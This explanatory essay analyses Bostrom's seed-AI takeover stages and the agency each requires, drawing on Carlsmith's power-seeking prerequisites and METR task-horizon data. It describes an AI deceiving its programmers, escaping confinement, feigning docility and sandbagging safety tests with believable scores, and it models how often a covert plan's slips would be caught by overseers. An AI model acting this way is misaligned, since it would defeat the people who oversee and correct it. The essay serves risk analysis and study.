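# How much agency each stage of the seed-AI takeover story requires

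## The four stages of the seed-AI takeover story

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence gains control over humanity's future against the wishes of the people who built it. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gives an influential account of how a single machine could do this in four stages. In the first stage, pre-criticality, people build a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design. In the second, recursive self-improvement, the program improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. It then prepares in secret during the third stage, covert preparation, and acts in the open during the fourth, overt implementation.

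Bostrom offered the sequence as an illustration and warned readers not to fixate on its details, which nobody can know in advance. Still, a machine that got through all four stages would have to plan ahead, keep to an aim and predict what people will do, and he wrote little about how much each stage requires these abilities.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to the seed AI

The mathematician I. J. Good had the core of the idea by 1951, when he guessed in his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* that a machine would go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an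 ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted the passage at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), including the claim that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not describe in that passage what a machine that was not docile would do. He saw the machine mainly as a way to save humanity, and his paper begins by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

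Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI". Yudkowsky (1998), in *Coding A Transhuman AI*, announced to a mailing list a long design document with a section headed "Seed AIs". In November 1999 he told another list member that he had invented the term. He defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It makes itself more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to build nanotechnology. He added that he was not worried about such a machine becoming humanity's nemesis. By the time of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had turned to designing goal systems that would make such a machine benevolent.

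Bostrom's definition is looser than Yudkowsky's. A seed AI can improve its own architecture, but in its early stages it may do so through trial and error, by taking in information, or with help from its programmers. It must understand its own workings only later. The wiki of the online community LessWrong defines a seed AI as a system that rewrites itself "without human intervention". By that definition, Bostrom's first stage would not contain a seed AI, since people do most of the improving there.

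### The four stages

Bostrom supposes that a machine superintelligence exists, wants to seize power, and has no peers. He then works through how it could have come about and what it could do.

In **pre-criticality**, people are the main agents. Scientists' research produces a seed AI, which depends on programmers who guide its development and "do most of the heavy lifting". The AI gradually takes over more of the work. Bostrom thinks it may be strong in mathematics and programming at this point but perhaps have little skill with people. The stage ends when the seed AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers.

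He ties that moment to a landmark he calls the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own actions, rather than other people's work on it, mainly drive its improvement. The definition has a simple mathematical form. Bostrom writes the growth rate of a system's intelligence as

dI/dt = O / R

where O is "optimization power", the quality-weighted design effort that anyone applies to the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. The effort comes from the system itself, from the project that runs it and from the rest of the world. Crossover is the point at which

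O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

From then on, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. In Bostrom's example, outside effort is a constant c, recalcitrance falls as 1/I, and outside effort alone doubles the system's capacity I every eighteen months. Once the system's own effort is included, the growth rate is dI/dt = (c + I) × I. At crossover I equals c, so capacity grows twice as fast as it would from outside effort alone. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity reaches a thousand times its crossover level just before month eighteen. Bostrom presents this as an illustration, and the curve would run into physical limits before it reached infinity.

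Being better than the programmers and contributing more than everyone else are different conditions, although Bostrom treats them as happening at roughly the same time. Ten thousand copies of a mediocre designer could do most of the work on a system while the best human programmer was still better than any of them.

During **recursive self-improvement**, the AI acts on itself. Each improvement makes it better at improving itself further, and Bostrom expects a rapid cascade of such cycles. The stage ends when the system is "strongly superintelligent", by which he means far beyond the combined intellectual capacity of present-day humanity.

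**Covert preparation** is the first stage in which the AI acts on the world outside itself, and the first in which Bostrom mentions its goals. The AI develops a plan for achieving "its long-term goals". The plan might include a period in which the AI hides its intellectual growth from its programmers. The AI might also pretend to be docile, as in what Bostrom elsewhere calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it may persuade its gatekeepers to give it an internet connection, or hack its way out. It may then spread to more hardware, earn or steal money, and get physical work done through automated laboratories, hired services or human collaborators. Bostrom treats secrecy as a likely part of this stage but doesn't define the stage by it. The stage ends when the AI is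 strong enough not to need secrecy.

In **overt implementation** the AI pursues its objectives directly and at full scale. Bostrom describes an opening "strike" that eliminates humanity and any automatic systems that could oppose the AI, perhaps with a weapon it had spread around the world during the covert stage. He also describes an AI so sure of its safety that it ignores people and destroys their habitat through construction. In other variants, the AI hijacks politics, manipulates markets or captures weapons. He gives this stage no end point, and after victory the AI goes on converting resources into whatever it values.

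### Decisive strategic advantage

The AI must hide until it is strong enough to strike, which roughly means having what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage: "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He first applies the phrase to AI projects. Whether a leading project gets such an advantage depends largely on how its lead over rivals compares with the length of its takeoff, the climb from human-level ability to strong superintelligence. He estimates from historical technology races that the leader is typically a few months to a few years ahead. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably end before the runner-up's began, while one lasting decades would leave time for several projects to go through it at once.

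In Chapter 6, Bostrom writes that a project that controlled the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but that the more immediate source of power is the system, which could assert itself against its makers.

This makes it a little puzzling that covert preparation comes where it does. If the advantage exists once superintelligence exists, the AI already has it when recursive self-improvement ends, yet it may still need to hide. The definition allows for this because it concerns what the holder is able to achieve and does not require that the holder could win an open fight today. Bostrom's superintelligence is intelligent enough to dominate before it has the physical means, and it uses covert preparation to acquire them. He thinks one duped or willing human helper would probably be enough to let it affect the physical world, as in a scenario of Yudkowsky's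 involving mail-ordered DNA.

### Six cognitive superpowers

IQ scores and chess ratings would be useless for measuring a superintelligence, so Bostrom describes its abilities in terms of six strategically important tasks. A system that sufficiently excels at one of these tasks has the matching "superpower".

| Superpower | Skills it covers | Where it does its work |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Recursive self-improvement: the AI raises its own ability and develops the other five |
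| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities for a distant goal | Covert preparation: the AI forms its plan |
| Social manipulation | Modeling people's psychology, persuasion | Covert preparation: the AI wins over gatekeepers and recruits helpers |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Covert preparation: the AI escapes and takes control of machines. Some variants of overt implementation: it captures weapons |
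| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Covert preparation: the AI perfects and hides a weapon, which it sets off in overt implementation |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Covert preparation: the AI pays for computing power, data and services |

Bostrom names the first five superpowers when describing the stages. The sixth, economic productivity, is an inference from the money-making he describes. The AI uses five of the six mainly during covert preparation. It uses none in pre-criticality, and its strike in overt implementation mostly uses what it prepared earlier.

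Bostrom defines superpowers relative to the abilities of others, in two ways. An AI has the superpower of intelligence amplification, technology research or economic productivity only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of global civilization combined. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, he compares the AI with the particular agents it faces, such as strategic rivals, the people it wants to influence, or computer security experts. The skill an AI needs in the covert stage therefore depends on how capable those agents are.

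### What Bostrom takes for granted

The sequence requires one system to keep the same long-term goals from the first stage to the last. Bostrom does not argue for this in the four-stage account. He explicitly sets aside how the AI would acquire a motive to seize power, and his first two stages include no goals. The growth equations have a term for design effort but none for what the system is trying to do. Elsewhere in the book, he imagines a programmer who gives the seed AI a simple final goal because that is the quickest way to get it working. That goal, or another that arises along the way, would have to survive every round of redesign.

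In a parenthesis on page 74, Bostrom writes that an AI might use its abilities to improve itself or to design a successor, which "for present purposes, comes to the same thing". The two are equivalent for the speed of growth, his subject on that page, but the remark makes it easy to overlook that they may not be equivalent for goals. A successor is a new system and could have different goals.

He does argue for unity among parts that exist at the same time. Identical copies could share a common goal, and an AI's modules, unlike a company's employees, need not have preferences of their own. An AI with "perfectly loyal parts" would find long secret projects easier because it would have no disgruntled staff who might inform on it. This argument doesn't cover a chain of versions in which each rewrites the next. His instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final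 goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, comes closer, but he states it for superintelligent agents, and the AI becomes one only when recursive self-improvement is over.

Bostrom also assumes that strategic skill arrives with self-improvement, and he gives a partial reason. A system that can amplify its own intelligence has every other intellectual ability within its "indirect reach", because it can build new mental modules as it needs them, including ones for empathy and political acumen. This is a reason to think the AI could become a strategist, but it doesn't explain when that would happen or what would prompt a system busy with AI research to notice that it lacked political acumen. In his account of covert preparation, Bostrom then assumes the AI has this skill by stipulating that it does not adopt a plan so stupid that present-day humans could see it was bound to fail.

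A few pages earlier, Bostrom is more careful and allows that a system might have some superpowers without the others. For example, a huge collective of humanlike minds might have great economic output without being equally good at strategy, though he says it is unclear whether such a gap could last. He also describes the reverse order, in which a system that is strong in strategizing but not yet in AI design maneuvers its programmers into focusing their improvement work on it. In that version, the scheming starts in pre-criticality, while people are still doing most of the work.

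The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the related assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book, he pointed out that the long growth in brain size before humans appeared had produced no such jump. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. If Davis is right, general intelligence does not explain how the AI gets through covert preparation, and the explanation has to come from more specific abilities, such as strategizing and social manipulation.

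### Barrett and Baum's pathway model

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute turned a similar sequence into a formal diagram in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016). In their five steps, humans create a seed AI, it improves itself in a takeoff, the takeoff yields one or more superintelligences, these gain decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, and they use it to cause a major global catastrophe. Barrett and Baum count both hardware and software improvements as self-improvement, and they allow for several superintelligences where Bostrom's story has one.

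Barrett and Baum's model, ASI-PATH, is a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers use for nuclear power plant safety. It puts the bad outcome at the top and branches downward into the events and conditions that would together produce it. Six conditions near the top must all hold for a catastrophe to occur. Three of them give the AI the power to cause one: a takeoff to superintelligence is possible, somebody creates a seed AI, and containment fails. The other three lead it to use that power: people fail to make its goals safe, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. Barrett and Baum treat each condition as true or false and attach no probabilities, because they judged many of the values too uncertain to estimate without much further research.

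Barrett and Baum's fault tree shows where people could intervene, with measures ranging from review boards for risky research to confinement of the AI. It shows much less about what the AI itself does. Barrett and Baum define containment as any measure that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, so the single condition that containment fails covers Bostrom's whole covert stage, including the AI's planning, deception and escape. Of the six conditions, only the one about the AI making its own goals safe allows its goals to change along the way, and that change would prevent the catastrophe.

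## Planning horizon, goal persistence and strategic modeling of humans

An AI that escaped containment and gathered strength in secret, as in Bostrom's third stage, would need three abilities that writers on AI often group together as "agency". It would have to act now for distant results, keep pursuing the same goal as its circumstances changed, and predict how people would respond. A system can be strong in one of these and weak in the others. The algorithm that picks the next video on a social media site may predict people's clicks very well but have no goal beyond the next few minutes.

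### Planning horizon

A system's planning horizon is how far ahead a consequence can be and still affect what the system does now. One way to find it is to ask whether the system would act differently if it learned that a distant consequence would be different but everything nearer would stay the same. If no change a year or more away would affect what it does today, its planning horizon is shorter than a year.

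A chess program may search twenty moves ahead and score the positions it reaches with a formula that estimates how the rest of the game will go. Its choices therefore depend on a result that may be sixty moves away, but its planning horizon ends with the game, however deep it searches. It would still play the winning move even if winning would lead the tournament's organizers to unplug it for good.

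In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power would help, but the AI might not have time to hack into the machines that could supply it. A human worker with the same deadline would rarely consider only those ten minutes. She won't copy a colleague's work without permission, even if that would get the job done, because she will have to face the colleague tomorrow. Her planning horizon is longer than her deadline because it depends on everything she cares about, including things beyond the job.

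A long planning horizon can require very little activity. An investor who buys shares at thirty for her retirement has a planning horizon of decades, but the purchase takes a few minutes and she may do nothing more about it for years.

A young squirrel buries nuts before it has ever lived through a winter, and it would presumably keep burying them even if it somehow learned that no winter was coming. Burying nuts helps the squirrel months later, but its expectations about winter don't drive the behavior, so its planning horizon is short. Training could likewise give an AI habits that happen to help it gain power later, without the AI having any plan to gain power.

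How long a horizon does power-seeking require? On Carlsmith's account, the AI must care about consequences far enough ahead that it has time both to get the power and to use it:

planning horizon ≥ time to get power + time to use it

An AI that needs three years to gain control and another year to use it must already care about what happens four years from now, but one that could do both in a month needs to care only about the next month. Greater speed could therefore make a short horizon sufficient without changing what the AI cares about. Carlsmith still expects many of the most problematic kinds of power-seeking to take "a decent amount of patience".

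Few agents have a planning horizon with a sharp cutoff. Suppose an AI values any result 1% less for each day it has to wait. A result a year away is then worth about 2.6% of what it would be worth today (0.99^365 ≈ 0.026). This AI would still prefer power in a year to a reward today if the power were worth more than about 39 times as much. Whether its horizon is long enough therefore depends on the size of the prize as well as the length of the wait.

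Carlsmith sees no strong argument that AIs with unbounded horizons would be commercially useful, and he thinks many tasks people want done are too short to reward large-scale power-seeking. Other tasks, such as helping a company grow or managing a retirement portfolio, require looking years ahead. A long horizon could also arise by accident, for example if an AI trained to be harmless took that to include minimizing harm in the distant future.

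### Task horizon

Planning horizon is different from the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates for leading models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the latter as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which an AI agent would succeed at a given rate. "Task horizon" is a clearer name for it.

To estimate it, METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, the curve has the form

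ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b ln t

where a and b are numbers that METR estimates from the data. The 50% task horizon is the length at which p equals one half, so ln t = a/b.

The hours in this measure are the time a human would need. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, and METR says a task horizon is not how long an AI can act by itself. The measure also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems, which a thousand people could split up, are not a thousand-hour task. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

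The investor's purchase takes a few minutes but has a planning horizon of decades. The programmer may spend sixteen hours debugging with no aim beyond getting the program to work. Similarly, an AI could have a task horizon of months and still not care what happened after it finished each task.

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% task horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure reflects the limits of the tasks as much as those of the model.

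Estimates for older models have changed a good deal too. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the same models. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for task horizons since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic timing error as large as the usual differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 16-hour estimate into about 7 or 37 hours.

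*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and finds that difficulty for the AIs hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Extending the length of tasks an AI can do from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

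METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models improved exponentially on some abilities but were weaker on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful.

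Agents also seem to perform worse at work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed on its own research tasks. In October 2026 they succeeded on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

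In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures like these to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can finish. He says benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a computer has to grade them. METR agrees that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and METR tested different models on different work, but it is a good reason not to read "16 hours" as two days of an ordinary researcher's job.

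For the takeover story, task horizons are mainly evidence about whether an AI can carry out a long series of steps in which each depends on the last. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seemed to struggle more with this than with the skill or knowledge that single steps required. They can fail this way because their mistakes accumulate or because they lose track of the goal.

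### Goal persistence

Goal persistence means choosing actions by the same aim over time, despite interruptions, pressure and the appeal of other aims. It differs from stubbornness, which means sticking to the same actions even when they no longer serve the aim. For example, a driver who finds the bridge to the hospital closed shows goal persistence if she takes another road, and stubbornness if she waits at the barrier.

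In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the AI's behavior reverses completely, although it may have had the same goal throughout. An observer who saw a helpful AI turn hostile could not tell from the change alone whether it had been waiting for years or had recently acquired a new goal.

Goal persistence also differs from having no competing aims. A chess program never loses on purpose to cheer up a child, but winning is its only aim, so its persistence is untested. A former smoker who wants a cigarette every evening and does not light one has kept a goal despite a competing desire.

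Today's language models are closer to the smoker in this respect. Their developers train them to be helpful, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these aims can conflict. Carlsmith requires only that some part of an AI's motivation concern outcomes in the world, so an aim that favored taking power might be one among many. For the AI to carry out a plan to take power, that aim would have to outweigh the others whenever they conflicted with it. Researchers have begun to measure how far language models drift from a goal when other aims compete with it.

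A model that keeps no memory between conversations may still favor the same outcomes every time, because its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Its aim then persists but its plans do not, since it does not know what it began in earlier conversations. To follow a plan across conversations, the model needs either notes that it can find again or a plan so obvious that it arrives at the same one each time. Carlsmith allows for something similar between separate AIs, which could coordinate by anticipating each other's behavior without exchanging messages.

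Copies also show that two systems can describe their goals in the same words but want different outcomes. Carlsmith imagines selfish copies of one model, each wanting power for itself, and compares them to clones of a "psychopathic egoist". The copies would fight over which of them got power. Goal persistence requires that the later system favor the same outcomes as the earlier one. If a selfish AI built a successor and gave it the goal "power for me", the successor would seek power for itself rather than for the AI that built it.

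### Strategic modeling of humans

Strategic modeling of humans means predicting how people will respond to the AI, including what they will conclude about it. A program that forecasts tonight's electricity demand predicts the behavior of millions of people without modeling them strategically, because it does not have to consider how they will react to the program.

To predict reactions, a system must treat its own actions as causes. A sales chatbot does this if it works out which customers will buy when it offers a discount. A chess program does this in a limited way when it considers the opponent's reply to each move, but it assumes a strong reply and would make the same prediction for a beginner as for a champion.

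Predicting what people will infer is harder. A poker player who bets heavily on a bad hand expects the others to conclude that it is a good one. Similarly, an AI might try to look weaker than it is in a safety test. If the previous version passed half the tasks, a score of zero would make the testers suspicious. The AI would have to choose a score they would expect from a harmless system slightly better than the last one, and fail the tasks such a system would find difficult. To do this well, it would need to know what information the testers already have.

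Misleading people doesn't always require such a model. A moth that looks like bark fools birds without predicting anything. An AI whose training rewarded human approval could pick up a reassuring tone that makes people trust it, without any concept of trust. To test whether a system is predicting what observers will think, one can change what they know. If a chatbot's readers could also see its private notes, a system that predicted their conclusions would choose different words, while one that spoke that way only out of habit would not.

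The difference affects how far each kind of system could get. A habit works on people like those the AI met in training, but it may fail against a security team that starts looking in new places. People also draw conclusions from things no one meant as messages, such as a jump in a data center's electricity use or a gap in its records. An AI that modeled only the people it talked to would miss much of the evidence against it.

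To talk a gatekeeper into connecting it to the internet during Bostrom's covert stage, the AI must mainly predict how that person will react to its arguments. But to hide its intellectual growth from its programmers, it must predict what they will infer from everything it does, including work unrelated to its plan.

### Carlsmith's prerequisites for power-seeking

Carlsmith lists conditions an AI must meet before it would seek power as the classic stories describe. He calls this going rogue, meaning trying to gain or keep power in problematic and unintended ways. Four conditions concern the AI's agency and two concern its motivation. Going rogue must also be the AI's best option overall.

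| Prerequisite | What the AI must have | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning | The ability to search over plans, choose among them by some criteria and carry them out | None of the three alone; planning horizon depends on it |
| Planning-driven behavior | Actions that, in the case at hand, actually result from such planning | Planning horizon |
| Adequate execution coherence | Future behavior steady enough that it carries out the plan it chooses now | Goal persistence |
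| Consideration of rogue options | A search over plans that includes going rogue, and enough understanding of the world to see what power would be good for | Strategic modeling of humans, in part |
| Consequentialism | Some concern for causing outcomes in the world | Planning horizon and goal persistence |
| Adequate time horizon | Concern that reaches far enough ahead to get power and use it | Planning horizon, with a minimum length |

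A language model can produce plans that don't drive its own behavior. For example, it can write a novel in which a character plans a bank robbery in detail. This shows that it can plan, but it is responding to a request for a novel, not trying to rob a bank. The definition of planning horizon accounts for this by counting only consequences that determine what the system does.

The three measures fit rogue options least well because none of them covers whether an AI's search turns up a plan for seeking power. An AI could look decades ahead, keep to its aims and understand people very well, yet never seek power because it never found such a plan. Carlsmith points out that it might have liked some of the plans it overlooked. Conversely, Carlsmith does not list skill at deceiving people as a separate prerequisite. It matters mainly because it makes a plan more likely to succeed, so it falls under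 his condition about the AI's best option.

Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of the agency and motivation prerequisites, and that developers are likely to build systems that meet all or nearly all of them. A good assistant that runs a company or completes a week-long coding project has to plan, stay on task and care about results. He is less sure about the time horizon, because how long it must be depends on what power the AI seeks and how fast it can get it.

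He also expects that people could get much useful intellectual work from AIs that do not meet the prerequisites. For example, searching code for hidden weaknesses or judging whether another AI's action looks suspicious does not seem to require an especially long planning horizon. This supports treating the measures separately, since a developer might be able to shorten an AI's horizon without making it worse at understanding people.

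### Sustained and concentrated demand

Carlsmith lists what an AI must have in order to choose a rogue plan, but not how often it would have to use each ability while carrying the plan out. The demand on an ability can be sustained, as for a spy who must keep up a false identity in almost every conversation for years, or concentrated in a few decisive steps, as for a burglar who has to open one difficult lock.

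Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a plan has n steps and the AI has a chance q of making a slip at each one. Some slips do no harm. A fatal slip ends the plan, either because someone notices it and acts on it or because the AI cannot undo it. If a slip is fatal with chance s, the chance of a fatal slip at any one step is q × s, and the AI gets past that step with probability 1 − qs. If the steps are independent, the plan survives all n of them with probability

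P = (1 − qs)^n

| Steps (n) | Chance of a slip at each step (q) | Chance that a slip is fatal (s) | Chance that the plan survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 37% |
| 5 | 10% | 100% | 59% |

When qs is small, P is close to e^(−nqs), so survival depends on the product nqs, the average number of fatal slips in the whole plan. A plan a hundred times as long is just as safe if slips are a hundred times less likely to be fatal, so length alone does not make a stage demanding. In the table, a thousand routine steps whose slips people mostly overlook are far safer than five decisive steps at which the AI succeeds 90% of the time. A plan with both would survive with a probability of 0.99 × 0.59, or about 58%, and almost all of the risk would come from the five decisive steps.

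To have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 steps when every slip is fatal, the AI can slip only about once in 9,500 steps. If one slip in a hundred is fatal, it can slip about once in 95 steps. With five decisive steps, it needs a success rate of about 98% on each to have the same 90% chance overall.

The slip chance q depends mostly on the AI and the difficulty of its task. The AI might briefly follow a competing aim, such as answering a question honestly when its plan requires a lie, or misjudge what an engineer will conclude from an odd request. The chance s that a slip is fatal to the plan depends more on the people around the AI. An odd request could end the plan in a laboratory where staff read the records every day but pass unnoticed in one where nobody does. The AI can also lower s if it is good at explaining slips away, which again takes strategic modeling.

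Published task horizons are a poor guide to reliability at this level. If an AI made errors at a constant rate and had a 50% task horizon of 16 hours, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### When slips are correlated

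The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk and that failures are independent, but real failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, the agent would have succeeded in all six on only about one task in 64. An AI with a long plan might likewise face a few steps that it would almost always get wrong, however often it tried. It would need to recognize those steps in advance and find a way around them.

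When any slip is fatal, a plan is more likely to succeed if slips are clustered than if they are independent, given the same average slip rate. For example, if there is a 90% chance that an AI never slips and a 10% chance that it slips on 1% of its steps, the average slip rate is 0.1%. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 90%, compared with 37% if slips were independent, because most of the slips fall in cases where the plan would fail anyway. Similarly, five decisive steps with a 90% chance of success each have a combined chance of 90% if they all succeed or fail together, compared with 59% if they are independent.

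A plan that relies on backups is less likely to succeed when the backups tend to make the same mistakes. If five copies of an AI each have a 90% chance of escaping notice and the plan needs only one of them, it succeeds 99.999% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 90% of the time when they always fail together. Carlsmith describes copies with the same weights as highly correlated in whether they are aligned with human wishes, and it seems reasonable to expect many of their mistakes to coincide too.

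A slip can also make people watch more closely. The earlier plan, with 1,000 steps, a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step and a 1% chance that a slip is fatal, survives 99% of the time. If the AI survives its first slip but the slip makes its overseers suspicious enough that each later one has a 50% chance of ending the plan, survival falls to about 84%, even though the AI slips no more often. About one such plan in four includes a second slip, and those plans account for nearly all of the failures.

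## Pre-criticality development

In pre-criticality, people build and improve the seed AI, and the AI works on the tasks they give it. This stage requires very little agency from the AI on any of the three measures. People choose the aim, plan the research and check the results, so they supply nearly all the long-term planning and persistence. When the AI makes a mistake, someone can usually reject the work and ask for it again.

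Suppose an AI agent does 1,000 research tasks and gets one in five wrong. If reviewers catch 95% of the errors, about ten flawed results get through, which the project has to repair later. An AI preparing a takeover in secret would probably fail with the same error rate. Even if only one error in a hundred ended the attempt, it would have about a 14% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

### The division of planning

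Suppose a company plans to train a much better model over the next two years, and an agent spends one afternoon speeding up the program that loads the training data. The agent only needs to plan to the end of the afternoon. If it learned that the company would delete the finished model, it would have no reason to write the program differently, whereas the manager who planned the project would probably cancel the project.

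The agent needs to keep its goal only until it finishes its current task. A fresh copy with no memory of that task can do the next one, because the staff and their documents keep the project on course.

The agent needs some understanding of people, since engineers often make vague requests and expect it to work out what they mean. This is not yet strategic modeling, because the engineers want the agent to guess correctly and it doesn't have to predict what they will conclude about it.

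| Measure | The least the AI needs | What people supply | Demand on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | Concern for the result of the current task, hours or days away | Research aims that reach months or years ahead | Low |
| Goal persistence | Keeping to an assigned task until it is done | Continuity from one task, and one model, to the next | Low, though sustained within a task |
| Strategic modeling of humans | Understanding requests | Judging how far to trust the AI | Close to none |

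The minimum agency this stage requires may be even lower. Bostrom allows an early seed AI to improve by trial and error, and a program can do that by trying thousands of settings and keeping the best one, without any representation of what the improvement is for.

### How companies measure AI's share of their research

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines added to its production code that its records attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines are also machine-generated.

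The share of lines of code a system writes does not measure how much it decides what the code should do. Compilers, which translate code into instructions a processor can run, have produced nearly all machine instructions for decades without planning anything.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, comes closer to measuring who directs the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Anthropic put more than 90% of its AI research and development at AL3 or above. It put 26% at AL4, up from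 less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

Anthropic based these ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists two problems that Anthropic acknowledges: the field has no standard method, and AI systems may misjudge work that AI has done. A rater biased toward AI would inflate the index, but a constant bias would not by itself explain a rise from 1% to 26%. Even if the ratings are accurate, "leads" means that the AI was in charge of a task a person gave it.

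OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Between January and July, more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often the agents succeeded and left out sessions whose outcome was unclear.

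OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Alone, this is weak evidence that the agents do little of the planning, because a decision to train a larger model may take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But the company also says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

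By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures how long the agents ran, which is a weak indicator of how much they achieved. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing while several agents work on "bounded pieces" of it.

All these measurements come from the companies themselves. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

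Staff surveys are the weakest part of this evidence. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which reviewed the polls, gave them very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, among other things.

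Accurate answers would not show how fast the company was moving either. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has already hit one such limit, because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude can write it.

### What human supervision remains

People supervise the choice of tasks and the final results much more closely than the individual actions in between. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system checked records of the agents' work afterward and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reached a person.

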